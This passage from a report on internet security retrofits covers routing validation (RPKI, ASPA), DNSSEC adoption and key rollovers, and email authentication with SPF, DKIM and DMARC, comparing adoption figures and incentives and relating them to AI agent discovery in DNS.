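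The contract rule could have the widest effect, because a carrier that filters routes for a government customer will probably filter them for others too. But the order only told procurement officials to consider the wording and amend their rules "as appropriate". US pressure can explain little of the recent worldwide growth in signing, because signing kept rising while the proposal for private networks stalled, and the largest single jump was in China.

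### False paths

An origin record covers only the end of a path. Cannon (2024), in *The Roadmap to Enhancing Internet Routing Security*, distinguishes errors in the information about a destination from errors in the route to it. Origin validation addresses the first kind of error.

An attacker can exploit this by copying the correct origin into a false path. According to Ipregistry, someone did this on 17 August 2022, using the network of a British hosting company to announce 256 of Amazon's addresses. The announcement listed an Amazon network as the origin and the hosting company as the next step on the path. Amazon's record allowed blocks that small, so the route was valid. Amazon was announcing a block of about two million addresses, and routers prefer smaller blocks, so they followed the attacker's route. The attacker kept the traffic for two and a half hours and stole about $235,000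 from users of a cryptocurrency service. A stricter record would have made the route for the smaller block invalid, but the attacker could still have announced the full block and competed with Amazon's route.

Many path errors are accidents. In a route leak, a network passes on a route to another network that should not have received it. For example, a small company with two internet providers might pass one provider's routes to the other and end up carrying traffic between them. The origin check does not detect the leak because the route's origin is still correct.

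Engineers standardised a full solution, BGPsec, in 2017. Each network signs the announcement before passing it on, so the receiver can verify every step. Routers have to do cryptographic work for each route, and the set of signatures is incomplete if even one network along the way does not take part. If half of all networks used BGPsec and each route crossed four networks at random, only one route in sixteen would arrive with a complete set. Early adopters would do all the extra work and get almost no benefit. Nine years later, according to Ipregistry, BGPsec remains essentially undeployed.

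A newer method, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), checks less but is much easier to introduce. Each network signs one list of the providers that carry its traffic (Caletka, 2026). A network that receives a route then looks for steps in the path that contradict the lists. In the 2022 attack, the hosting company appeared to be passing on Amazon's route as a provider would. If Amazon had signed a list without that company on it, networks that checked could have rejected the route.

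ASPA uses the same certificates and repositories as origin records, and the routers again need no cryptography. A signed list is useful even when other networks on the path have not signed one. Ipregistry cites an estimate that ASPA could reduce the number of networks affected by route leaks by up to 96% if it is widely adopted.

Signing has begun to grow quickly from a very low base. APNIC's annual review counted 87 networks with a provider list at the end of 2024 and 556 a year later. By 26 July 2026 the total was 2,229, or 2.5% of networks. Registries again drove the growth by adding ASPA to their hosted tools. The European registry did so in 2025 and the North American one by January 2026, and APNIC (2026) announced support in July.

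The standard is late. *A Profile for Autonomous System Provider Authorization* (Snijders, Azimov and colleagues, 2026) had a target of March 2026 for submission for publication, but another draft came out on 29 July. The group responsible now requires several working, compatible implementations before it publishes a standard. Some open-source routing software can already check provider lists, but makers of commercial routers were reportedly still working on it in early 2026. As with origin records, networks are signing provider lists well before most networks can check them.

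## Domain names: signing the answers (DNSSEC)

Routing security spread fastest where one body could sign for thousands of networks. DNS Security Extensions (DNSSEC) is an older, comparable safeguard for the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. But most owners of domain names have to arrange the signing themselves, and few have done so.

### How a forged answer gets in

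When someone opens example.com, their device requests the site's address from a resolver, a server that looks up names for many users. Internet providers run many resolvers, and Google and Cloudflare offer public ones. If the resolver has no stored answer, it queries a root server, which refers it to the servers for .com. Those refer it to the servers for example.com, which return the address. The resolver sends the address to the device and stores it for later requests.

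In the original design, the resolver attaches a number between 0 and 65,535 to each question and accepts the first matching reply that repeats the number. An attacker who guesses the number before the real reply arrives can supply a false address. The resolver then sends all its users to the attacker's server until the stored answer expires.

For a long time attackers had few chances to guess, because a resolver doesn't ask again while it has a stored answer. In 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found that an attacker could get around this by asking the resolver for a series of names that don't exist, such as 1.example.com and 2.example.com. Each request gave the attacker a new chance to guess, and one correct guess could plant false directions for the whole of example.com.

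Engineers expected the discovery to drive adoption of DNSSEC, and Internet News' *VeriSign Signs .com for DNSSEC* (2011) opens with the discovery. But resolvers also adopted a quicker remedy. They began to send each question from a random port (a numbered channel on the computer), so an attacker had to guess the port as well. That raised the number of combinations from about 65,000 to as many as four billion. Anyone who ran a resolver could make this change alone and benefit immediately, which probably made DNSSEC seem much less urgent.

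### The chain of signatures

A resolver that checks DNSSEC starts with the root's public key, which it already holds. It uses that key to verify a signed record in the root that contains a fingerprint of the key for .com. The .com servers supply a signed fingerprint of the key for example.com, and the resolver uses that key to verify the address. An attacker who changes the address cannot produce a matching signature, so the resolver returns an error instead of the false address. Signatures also cover the answer that a name does not exist.

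As in routing, checking works before everyone has signed. Each level of the system provides signed proof of which names below it have keys, so an attacker can't pass off a signed name as an unsigned one by removing the signatures. However, if the owner signs example.com but .com holds no fingerprint of the key, the chain is incomplete and resolvers treat the name as unsigned.

DNSSEC is weakest between the resolver and the user's device. Most devices leave signature checking to the resolver, which reports success by setting a single marker in its reply. APNIC points out that anyone between the device and the resolver can alter that reply if the connection is unencrypted. When a check fails, the resolver reports an ordinary server failure, and more than a third of the time the device asks another resolver. If that one doesn't check signatures, the user may still get the forged answer.

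### Thirty years of slow signing

Engineers published the first DNSSEC standard in 1997 and a revision in 1999. That version was impractical because, as APNIC explains, a change to the root's key would have forced every signed domain below it to replace its keys too. New standards in 2005 removed this dependency. The root was signed in 2010, according to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, and .com followed in the spring of 2011.

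From then on, the owner of any .com name could join the chain, but hardly anyone did. Verisign (2011), which runs .com, counted 1,488 signed .com names on 1 June out of more than 90 million, or about one in 60,000. One company had signed over 500 of its own domains under .com and .net.

The share has grown since, but very unevenly. Internet Society's *State of DNSSEC Deployment 2016* (2016) gives figures for several domains at the end of that year. *2025 State of DNSSEC* (2025), by the security company Whisper, gives a larger count of generic domains, which include .com and .org but not country domains. CircleID's *Pakistan’s .Pk Is Now DNSSEC-Signed, but Only One Domain Validates* reports a scan of Pakistan's domain.

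| Names | Date | Share signed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| .com | End of 2016 | About 0.5% | Internet Society |
| .br (Brazil) | End of 2016 | About 24% | Internet Society |
| .nl (Netherlands) | End of 2016 | About 45% | Internet Society |
| .cz (Czech Republic) | End of 2016 | Over 50% | Internet Society |
| .gov (US government) | End of 2016 | About 88% of those measured | Internet Society |
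| 209 million generic names | December 2025 | 4.7% | Whisper |
| Generic names among the top million sites | December 2025 | 12.6% | Whisper |
| .pk (Pakistan) | October 2026 | One name in 158,561 with a complete chain | CircleID |

Whisper put growth in 2025 at 8%. If that rate continued and the total number of names stayed the same, the signed share of generic domains would take about 30 years to rise from 4.7% to half.

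Checking is much more common than signing, the reverse of the pattern in routing. CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn’t Need a Better Story* reports that 36% of users' lookups worldwide went through a resolver that checks signatures in 2025, while 7% of domains had a complete chain. An internet provider or public resolver operator can turn on checking for all its users at once, whereas signing usually takes a decision for each domain. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that about 99% of the users measured there can have signatures checked, but the country's own domain, .gh, remains unsigned.

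If users visited all domains equally, these worldwide rates would protect about 2.5% of lookups (0.36 × 0.07). The real figure is probably somewhat higher, because popular sites sign more often. *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (TechnologyChecker, 2026) reports that 10.36% of queries to Cloudflare's public resolver in September 2026 were for signed domains. Cloudflare checks all of those signatures itself, but only 0.54% of queries counted as validated end to end.

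### Why owners hold back

Before DNSSEC, the owner of a domain could set up its DNS records once and leave them alone. With DNSSEC, someone has to renew the signatures before they expire, and anyone who replaces a key must make sure that the level above gets the new fingerprint. A mistake can take the site offline for every user whose resolver checks signatures. The owner gets protection against an attack that may never come, and visitors see no difference between a signed site and an unsigned one.

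Companies that run resolvers also take a risk when they turn on DNSSEC checking. When a large US internet provider first did so, nasa.gov had a fault in its keys. The provider's resolvers withheld the address, as the standard requires, so its customers lost access to the site at a time of strong public interest in NASA. According to APNIC, the provider could either turn DNSSEC off again or keep a manual list of names whose failures it would ignore. The error was NASA's, but it affected only customers of providers that checked.

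More checking makes a signature more useful, but it also increases the number of visitors a mistake will cut off.

CircleID's August article argues that signing a domain and keeping it signed is still harder than it should be, especially replacing keys and coordinating with registrars, the companies that sell domain names. It disputes the view that DNSSEC mainly has an image problem after two decades of outages and hostile blog posts. Registrars' own use of DNSSEC gives the article's argument some support. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the domain name system, requires the registrars it accredits to offer DNSSEC to customers. Yet only 9.46% of 698 registrars' own domains had it enabled, according to CircleID's *Registrars Must Offer DNSSEC, but Fewer Than One in Ten Use It*. These companies know the technology and sell it, so ignorance can hardly be the main reason so few use it.

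### Did web encryption make it unnecessary?

Web encryption gave site owners another defense against forged addresses. A browser that reaches the attacker's server checks for a certificate for example.com. The attacker normally can't present one, so the browser shows a warning. Browsers introduced certificates in the mid-1990s, well before DNSSEC was usable. Owners could buy one without the daily work of signing.

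Critics conclude that DNSSEC adds cost and fragility to address a problem that certificates already solve well enough. APNIC wrote in 2019 that, after twenty years of refinement, DNSSEC had so far failed, particularly in browsers. It attributed this partly to certificates' head start.

Defenders of DNSSEC reply that certificates depend on the DNS. Before issuing the most common kind, a certificate authority uses the DNS to check that the applicant controls the domain, and checks nothing else. An attacker who can forge the DNS answers the authority receives may therefore obtain a genuine certificate. Browsers also trust many authorities equally, so everyone's security depends on the least careful one. DNSSEC has only one chain of trust for each name, though this makes the root a single point of failure.

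APNIC was not ready to dismiss DNSSEC completely. It argued that site owners' many years of spending on certificates showed real demand for proof that a site is authentic, and that certificate authorities and browser makers had commercial reasons to resist a rival.

DNSSEC's defenders are right that certificates leave a gap, but closing it gives a domain owner little that customers would notice. DNSSEC has needed outside incentives to spread widely.

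### Discounts, automatic signing and mandates

The Dutch and Swedish registries, which run .nl and .se, gave registrars a discount for each signed domain. The discount was small per domain, but a large registrar could automate signing once and collect it on its whole portfolio. The discounts also moved the work from domain owners, who gained little from signing, to companies with the staff to do it. By the end of 2016, .nl had about 90 times the signing rate of .com. Part of the gap may come from other differences between the markets, since the discounts weren't randomly assigned.

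Hosting companies can do the same without a discount if they sign customers' names by default. A company that runs the DNS for many names can create the keys and renew the signatures automatically. In June 2011, one registrar already accounted for almost 1,000 of the roughly 2,200 signed names under .com and .net.

The host often can't add the key's fingerprint to the level above on its own, because that usually goes through the registrar. In Pakistan, CircleID found 1,230 names with signatures but no fingerprint in .pk, so their owners or hosts had done most of the work but got no protection. Some registries, including the Czech one, now collect new fingerprints automatically from the domains themselves, but several major domains still lack this automation.

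Government mandates produced the highest signing rate. In 2008, shortly after Kaminsky's discovery became public, the White House budget office ordered federal agencies to sign their .gov domains by December 2009. Seven years after the deadline, about 88% of the measured .gov names were signed, which fell short of full compliance but was far above the 0.5% in .com. The order applied only to organisations the US government controls, much like the government's later rules on routing.

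The requirement that registrars offer DNSSEC had less effect because domain owners still have to ask for it to be switched on.

### Replacing the key at the top

Every resolver that checks signatures needs the current public key of the root. If that key changes, a resolver without the new one can no longer verify any signed name. Resolvers can update themselves automatically by trusting a new key once they have observed it in the root for 30 days, but some older or badly configured systems don't do this.

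ICANN manages the root key and has replaced it twice. It planned the first change for 2017 but postponed it to 11 October 2018. Domain Brief, a German newsletter on the domain industry, reported that few problems followed, in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*.

For the second change, ICANN published the new key on 11 January 2025, 21 months before it was needed. ICANN found that by July 2026 more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. That figure excludes resolvers that don't report, which may well be worse maintained.

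The switch took place on 11 October 2026. Domain Brief reported no known major disruption in the first days. ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned, but that it had received reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain. ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

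Some of the failures came from outdated software. A mail server administrator reported that machines running Ubuntu 22.04 or older could no longer look up signed domains and that emails had got stuck. Niiranen (2026), in *ASUS missed the key*, tested a year-old ASUS router with the latest official firmware, released on 31 August, and found that the firmware contained only the old root key. The main Reddit site loaded, but its images didn't, because the router rejected the genuine addresses of the image servers. The same lookups worked through Google and Cloudflare, and also through the router when Niiranen bypassed the check.

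The makers of an unofficial version of the firmware had added the new key in February, so the hardware was not the obstacle. However early ICANN announces a key, it can't install it in other companies' products. The easiest way for users of such a router to restore their connection is to turn DNSSEC off, and some will probably never turn it on again.

ICANN next plans a harder change, from the signature method RSA to ECDSA. It intends to create an ECDSA key in 2027 and retire RSA in 2029. ICANN's *Proposed Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) reports that the organisation received 12 comments on the plan and left its structure unchanged. One complaint was that the plan had no defined criteria for adjusting the schedule, and ICANN has promised to publish criteria for moving from one phase to the next.

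### Putting agents in the domain name system

The traveller's assistant from the first section needs to find a travel agency's AI agent and know that it has reached the right one. A2A has no standard registry for this. In September 2026, Domain Brief reported half a dozen proposals for listing agents in the DNS, and two of the most developed treat DNSSEC very differently.

DNS for AI Discovery (DNS-AID), originally named BANDAID, requires DNSSEC. *Efficient and Secure Discovery for AI Agents* (Seethiraju, Thakar and colleagues, 2026) describes how each agent gets a domain name that includes its capabilities, and a record under that name gives its network address and other details. The owner also publishes a fingerprint of the server's certificate (a technique called DANE). An assistant that connects can compare the certificate it receives with the fingerprint, so a certificate issued to an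 impostor by mistake would not match. Without DNSSEC, an attacker could forge both the fingerprint and the address.

Agent Name Service (ANS) includes DNSSEC only in its higher levels. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes a registration authority that checks whether the applicant controls a domain and issues a certificate for a particular version of the agent. Each change to the software needs a new version number. The authority also records every registration in a public log that nobody can alter afterwards. Assistants can choose how much to verify, depending on the stakes.

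| Proposal | What the assistant verifies | Needs DNSSEC? |
|---|---|---|
| DNS-AID | Signed address and certificate fingerprint | Yes |
| ANS, Bronze | Certificates | No |
| ANS, Silver | Certificates and a fingerprint in the DNS | Yes, for the fingerprint |
| ANS, Gold | The same, plus the entry in the public log | Yes, for the fingerprint |

Seethiraju and colleagues, who work for Verisign and so have a stake in the answer, asked whether all the necessary information would fit in one DNS reply. They estimated the reply's size from 119,757 service addresses and the tool names of MCP servers. An address, a list of capabilities and a protocol name took 609 bytes. A signature, a certificate fingerprint and the usual packaging brought the total to 1,026 bytes, within the recommended limit of 1,232 for a single-packet reply.

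This allows 494 bytes for capabilities. With everything else unchanged, the limit would leave room for about 700. In their data, 95% of servers with detectable tools needed 572 bytes or less, but the largest 1% needed more than 1,900. So a few percent at most would need a shorter description or a slower type of connection, and size is therefore not the main obstacle to signed agent records.

Low coverage is a bigger problem. If assistants accepted only signed names today, the owners of more than 95% of generic domains would have to sign them before they could offer an agent. With ANS, those owners could start at Bronze, but they could not move up without a signed domain. Assistants would then have to accept Bronze too or lose contact with most agents.

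In some ways, DNSSEC would be easier to introduce for agents than for websites. Few organisations publish agent records yet, so signing could be required from the start without breaking much that is already in use. The requirement would also give domain owners a reason to sign that they have lacked so far, because signing would bring them requests from assistants. The software library inside an assistant could check the signatures itself, so it would not have to rely on the weak last link between a device and its resolver.

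DNSSEC would still only partly establish who an agent belongs to. It proves that a record comes from whoever controls a domain, but an impostor can register a similar-looking domain and sign its records correctly. Courtney and colleagues give the example of a company's agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent and can't tell whether the domain belongs to the supplier. ANS lets an agent add an identifier for the legal organisation behind it, but this is optional.

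The two problems can also make each other worse. Suppose the hotel chain has never signed its main domain. Signing only a subdomain for its agent wouldn't complete the chain of signatures, because the main domain above it would still be unsigned. The company could sign the main domain, but a mistake might then take its whole website offline for many visitors. Or it could register a separate domain for the agent, which would be safer to experiment with but would look much like an impostor's to the traveller's assistant.

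## Email: proving who sent a message (SPF, DKIM and DMARC)

Most domain owners have never had a strong reason to sign their domain names with DNSSEC, but since 2024 those who send email in bulk have had one to prove where it comes from, because the largest mailbox providers may otherwise refuse it. They prove it with Sender Policy Framework (SPF), DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM), and Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC). DMARC has spread much further than DNSSEC, but the owners of more than half of the domains that use it ask receivers to do nothing when a message fails the DMARC check.

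### One message, three checks

According to Blechschmidt and Stock's *Extended Hell(o)*, email's core rules date from the 1970s, when security played little part in protocol design. A message has two sender addresses. Mail servers use the first, the envelope address, when they pass the message along, and they return failure notices to it. The second appears in the "From" line that the recipient reads. The sender's software fills in both, and the original rules don't require anyone to check them, so an attacker can write any address in either.

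Suppose the hotel chain emails a booking confirmation from hotel.example to the traveller's Gmail account. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) explains what each safeguard adds. For SPF, the hotel publishes a DNS record listing the servers that may send its mail. Gmail takes the domain from the envelope address, looks up that domain's list and checks whether the connecting server is on it. SPF doesn't check the From line, so an impostor can pass by putting their own domain on the envelope and the hotel's in the From line.

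With DKIM, the hotel's server signs the body of the message and some of its headers, including the From line. The signature names a domain, and Gmail fetches that domain's public key from the DNS to verify the signature. If a message has no signature, Gmail can't tell whether it came from an attacker or from a legitimate sender who doesn't use DKIM. An impostor can also add a valid signature from their own domain.

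DMARC deals with both problems. Gmail compares the domain in the From line with the domain that passed SPF and the domain in the valid DKIM signature, and at least one has to match. Normally a subdomain such as mail.hotel.example counts as a match. The hotel also publishes a DMARC record to tell receivers that it uses these checks and what it wants them to do with messages that fail. Gmail can then treat a message that claims to be from hotel.example but lacks proof as suspicious, without refusing mail from every domain that hasn't adopted DMARC.

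| Message with hotel.example in the From line | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hotel sends it directly | Passes for hotel.example | Passes for hotel.example | Pass |
| An impostor sends it, using cheap-rooms.example | Passes for cheap-rooms.example | Passes for cheap-rooms.example | Fail, as neither domain matches |
| A university forwards it unchanged to a former student | Fails, as the server is not on the hotel's list | Passes for hotel.example | Pass |
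| A mailing list adds a footer and sends it on | Passes for the list's domain | Fails, as the text has changed | Fail, although nobody forged anything |

### None, quarantine and reject

The current standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets domain owners choose one of three policies for messages that fail its checks, but the receiver always makes the final decision. With "none", the owner expresses no preference, and receivers handle failed messages as they otherwise would. With "quarantine", the owner marks them as suspicious, and receivers usually put them in the spam folder. With "reject", the owner declares that they are not genuine, and receivers that follow the policy refuse to deliver them.

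Under "none", which blocks nothing, an owner can still ask receivers for regular reports on which servers send mail in the domain's name and whether that mail passes. A hotel chain might discover a forgotten server, or an outside company that sends its newsletter without the right signature. If the chain had started with "reject", it would have lost that mail. Herr and Levine warn that an owner may need many months of reports to be sure nothing is missing.

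The first SPF standard dates from 2006, according to *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), and the current DKIM standard dates from 2011. DMARC followed in 2012, and its developers published the specification in 2015 as an informational document, which ranks below a formal standard. DMARC joined the standards track only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026). Google had begun requiring bulk senders to use it more than two years earlier.

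### How Yahoo and AOL broke mailing lists

In spring 2014, attackers sent millions of people phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The messages seemed to come from acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. *Yahoo to Expand Use of Strict DMARC Policy* (2015), from the group that promotes DMARC, explains that the attackers had secretly gathered data on who knew whom. In early April, Yahoo changed its DMARC policy for yahoo.com to "reject". Bird's *Yahoo's Bold Move* quotes a Yahoo executive who wrote that this nearly stopped the forgeries overnight. AOL did the same later that month, with similar results.

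The change worked so quickly because many mailbox providers already checked DMARC. According to Bird, a company that sells email services, those providers hosted 85% of mailboxes in the United States and 60% worldwide. Yahoo's one new record therefore took effect at Gmail, Hotmail and Comcast without further work by those companies.

It also stopped legitimate mail. The email engineer John Levine, who later co-edited the current DMARC standard, described the damage in *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list in the world* (2014). A mailing list sends a copy of each member's message to every subscriber. The list uses its own envelope address to collect failure notices, so SPF no longer matches the author's domain. Most lists also add a subject tag or a footer, which breaks the DKIM signature. When a woman posted to Levine's church list from her Yahoo account, Gmail,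 Hotmail, Comcast and Yahoo itself all refused copies.

The refusals also harmed subscribers with no connection to Yahoo. List software treats repeated refusals as a sign that an address is dead, so it could unsubscribe people at Gmail because their provider had refused Yahoo users' messages. Providers refused these messages from Levine's lists even though the lists sent no spam and used both SPF and DKIM. Some supporters of DMARC had argued that providers would recognise mailing lists and exempt them.

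Yahoo gave list operators no advance notice. Popovitch (2014), in *Re: Yahoo DMARC breakage*, reproduces a reply in which Elizabeth Zwicky of Yahoo wrote that the company's public statements acknowledged that it had broken significant uses of email. Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, thought Yahoo probably had too few users on mailing lists to worry about them while its domain was under such heavy abuse. If so, Yahoo gained most of the benefit and left much of the burden to others. Yahoo did give four weeks' notice in October 2015, before extending the policy to two smaller domains.

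List operators made the first repairs. Levine changed his software to replace yahoo.com addresses in the From line with "Address redacted". Herr and Levine report that all mailing list software has since adopted a similar workaround. Some lists show their own address as the sender, and others show an altered version of the author's. The messages get through, but the From line is now less accurate about who wrote them, which works against DMARC's purpose of preventing false senders.

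The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, formed a group in August 2014 to find a better solution. The most prominent attempt was Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), finished in 2019. With ARC, a mailing list records whether a message passed the checks on arrival and signs that record before sending the message on. The receiver still has to decide whether to trust the list, because a spammer could sign a false record.

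ARC never became widely used, and twelve years after Yahoo's change, the repair that works is the one list operators could make on their own. *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, an IETF draft (Adams and Levine, 2026), recommends that unrelated senders and receivers stop relying on ARC and moves its lessons into a planned successor to DKIM. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* still requires ARC records on forwarded and mailing list messages.

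The travel agency's agent from the first section could run into the same problem. It receives one request from the traveller's assistant, splits it up and sends a new request to the hotel. If the hotel required the assistant's original signature on an unaltered request, it would reject the agency's request even though the agency was doing its job properly.

### The large providers set a minimum

In October 2023, Google announced requirements for anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages to Gmail addresses in a day. Its post *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* explains that many bulk senders don't secure their systems properly, which lets attackers hide among them. Yahoo announced similar rules. Since February 2024, Google has required bulk senders to use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record (a policy of "none" is enough), and have a From line that matches at least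 one of the two checks.

Microsoft joined in May 2025. Länge and colleagues report that it also accepts "none" but explicitly recommends "reject".

Google enforced the requirements in stages. It first returned error codes that identified the problem, then in November 2025 began increasing temporary and permanent refusals. Google may refuse mail that fails SPF, DKIM or the match with the From line, or put it in the spam folder. For a missing DMARC record, the only penalty Google lists is the loss of help with delivery problems, although one of its error codes also covers slowing such mail down.

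Senders can't easily avoid the rules by sending less mail. Anyone who reaches the threshold once permanently counts as a bulk sender, and Google counts all mail from the same main domain, including its subdomains, toward the threshold.

As with Visa and Mastercard's encryption rule for online merchants, each sender has a reason to comply however few others have done so.

Google's own figures suggest a large effect. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders began following best security practices. If the first two figures cover the same messages, the number of unauthenticated messages fell from about 408 billion to 143 billion. An earlier Google rule, which required only some form of authentication, had already cut unauthenticated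 messages by 75%, according to SiliconANGLE (2023).

Nobody outside Google can check these numbers, and Google has an interest in showing that its rules work. Some senders probably added authentication while others had their mail rejected, and both could have contributed to the fall. Neither figure measures how much phishing reached people.

DMARC records are public, so outsiders can count them. Fewer than 5% of domains had one before 2019, according to studies cited by Länge and colleagues. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found valid records for 29.1% of the 1.8 million most visited domains in 2023, 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in early 2026. Valimail counted 2.5 million domains that added authentication or a DMARC record in the first 60 days of 2024. Both companies sell DMARC services, but *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026)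 also found a clear jump in adoption when the 2024 rules arrived.

The US government had already issued a stricter mandate, but like its earlier order on DNSSEC, it covered only the government's own domains. In October 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to publish DMARC records within 90 days and to move to "reject" within a year. Google, Yahoo and Microsoft have not set a deadline for that final stage.

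### Why so many owners stop at "none"

The share of domains with a DMARC record depends heavily on which domains researchers count. The largest count here, by the company Red Sift, covers 73.3 million domains, according to a comparison by DMARCguard (2026).

| Domains counted | Date | Have a DMARC record | Ask for quarantine or rejection | Ask for rejection | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 most popular | December 2025 | 58.4% | Not given | 14.8% (with reports) | Länge and colleagues |
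| 1 million most popular | July 2026 | 45.8% | 21.5% | Not given | Berezin |
| 1.8 million most visited | Early 2026 | 52.1% | 22.9% | 8.9% (with reports) | EasyDMARC |
| 73.3 million | December 2025 | 14.9% | Not given | 2.5% | DMARCguard |

The percentages for the top million follow from Berezin's counts. He found 458,467 domains with a DMARC record, and the owners of 46.9% of them asked receivers to quarantine or reject every message that failed the DMARC check.

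The largest sample probably includes many domains that send little or no mail. Adoption looks much higher when measured by messages instead of domains. DMARCguard cites a pass rate of 89% for email Cloudflare processed in early 2026.

Owners stop at "none" partly because the bulk sender rules require no more. The most common record in Berezin's data, which 58,064 domains publish word for word, contains only the version number and "none". It has no address for reports, so these owners meet the requirement without blocking forgeries or learning about them.

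A stricter DMARC policy also puts the domain owner's own mail at risk. Länge and colleagues scanned the top 100,000 sites daily from April to December 2025 and found 185 domains that adopted a stricter policy, usually quarantine, and then removed their DMARC record. The researchers suspect that too many genuine messages had failed DMARC checks.

Some owners have good reasons to stay at "none". Herr and Levine advise against "reject" for any domain whose users might post to mailing lists. An owner who still wants "reject" should first spend at least a month at "none", then equally long at "quarantine", and compare the results. The standard forbids receivers from refusing a message solely because the owner's policy is "reject". Herr and Levine concede that few receivers take steps to protect mailing list traffic and that their own advice is unlikely to change this.

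A minority of domains move from "none" to a stronger policy. At the start of the study by Länge and colleagues, 19,625 domains had a policy that blocked nothing but collected reports. By December, eight months later, 2,225 of them (11%) had moved to one that protected recipients and still collected reports. Over the same period, the share of all 100,000 sites with full rejection and reports rose from 13.1% to 14.8%. At that pace, it would take about 14 more years to reach 50%.

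Berezin found no such progress in the wider top million. Among domains with a DMARC record, the share that enforced it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the 30 days to mid-July 2026. New records set to "none" may have outnumbered the existing records that owners tightened.

Thaler advised stating in advance what must happen before the next phase of a transition begins. The bulk sender rules set no next phase for DMARC policies. A hotel that began by recording unsigned calls from assistants without refusing them could easily get stuck at that stage too, unless it also announced when refusals would start.

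### Depending on a few providers

Google could bring about this change because so many people use Gmail. Organisations have also moved their own email to a few large companies. Berezin reports that the share of popular mail-receiving domains running their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026. Google now receives mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%, while the next largest named provider receives mail for 1.9%.

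These figures show that an overly strict filter at Google or Microsoft could simultaneously affect more than a third of the domains counted, and Berezin points out that email offers no graceful fallback when a provider refuses a message. The figures don't directly measure Google's power over bulk senders, because they count organisations' domains and Google's bulk sender rules protect only personal Gmail accounts.

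Small senders have less help in meeting the rules. Most send fewer than the threshold of 5,000 messages a day, but a charity that emails 6,000 Gmail subscribers in one day has to meet the same requirements as a large retailer. In a survey by Mailgun, which sells email services, 37% of senders hadn't heard of the 2024 rules, although most bulk senders had. Berezin adds that anyone who sets up their own mail server in 2026 will struggle to get its mail accepted at scale.

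Yahoo's 2014 policy had a similar effect on small businesses that used a yahoo.com address but sent their newsletters through another company. Bird expected them to need their own domains. A domain costs little, but the owner has to maintain the SPF, DKIM and DMARC records or pay someone else to do it.

### Spammers can pass the checks too

A spammer can register a domain, publish all three records and sign every message correctly. Herr and Levine stress that a pass shows only that the domain's owner authorised the use of the name, not that the message is safe or the owner is honest. DMARC also doesn't cover lookalike domains or the display name, which many email programs show instead of the address. An impostor could use the hotel's name as the display name and pass every check with their own domain.

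Genuine accounts can also send abuse. In *Re: Yahoo DMARC breakage*, Kulawiec (2014) objected that Yahoo's new policy would do nothing about the spam and phishing that came from Yahoo's own systems, which he considered the largest abuse problem.

Authentication is still useful against spam because it lets receivers judge a domain by its past behaviour. Without it, an impostor could ruin the hotel's reputation or exploit it. Google therefore also asks bulk senders to keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.1%, and requires them to keep it below 0.3%. If they exceed 0.3%, more of their mail misses the inbox, and they can't get help with delivery problems until they have stayed below that level for seven days in a row. A spammer can abandon a domain with a bad record and buy another, but Google expects senders to increase their volume gradually, which limits how much a new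 domain can send at first.

An agent with a verified identity could likewise move the wrong booking, or move the right one without asking. To judge the agent's conduct, the hotel would need something like Gmail's spam reports, such as a count of how often customers reverse the agent's changes. But a single hotel chain would see only a small part of the agent's work, whereas Gmail can compare reports about a sender from all its users.

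## Web encryption and caller ID: retrofits pushed by browsers and by law

Origin records took more than a decade to cover about half of all routes, as DMARC records did to cover about half of popular email domains, and DNSSEC is still far from that level. Web encryption spread faster. Between 2015 and about 2020, it grew from a minority of page loads in Google's Chrome browser to nearly all of them, without any general law requiring websites to adopt it. Caller ID authentication in the United States had a legal deadline of June 2021, but five years later only slightly more than half of calls arrived with a signature.

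### From a minority of page loads to nearly all

Browsers request pages through a protocol called HTTP. HTTPS sends the same messages over a connection encrypted by another protocol, Transport Layer Security (TLS), so nobody on the network between the browser and the website can read or alter the page. The browser checks the site's certificate before it loads the page.

Netscape, an early browser maker, introduced HTTPS in the mid-1990s, mainly to protect payments and passwords. Twenty years later, 55–70% of page loads still used plain HTTP, according to *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues). *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) gives Chrome's figures since then. Figures for Mozilla's Firefox browser come from Threatpost, Slashdot's *EFF Applauds 'Massive Change' to HTTPS*, Tech Newsday's *Let's Encrypt issues three billionth certificate* and Willison (2025).

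| Date | Browser | Page loads over HTTPS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Chrome | 30–45% | Thompson and colleagues |
| Start of 2016 | Firefox | 39% | Willison |
| Early 2017 | Firefox | 50% | Threatpost |
| End of 2017 | Firefox | 66% | Slashdot |
| 2019 | Chrome | 72–95% | Aas and colleagues |
| About 2020 | Chrome | 95–99% | Thompson and colleagues |
| November 2022 | Firefox | 82% | Tech Newsday |
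| Late 2025 | Firefox | About 80% | Willison |

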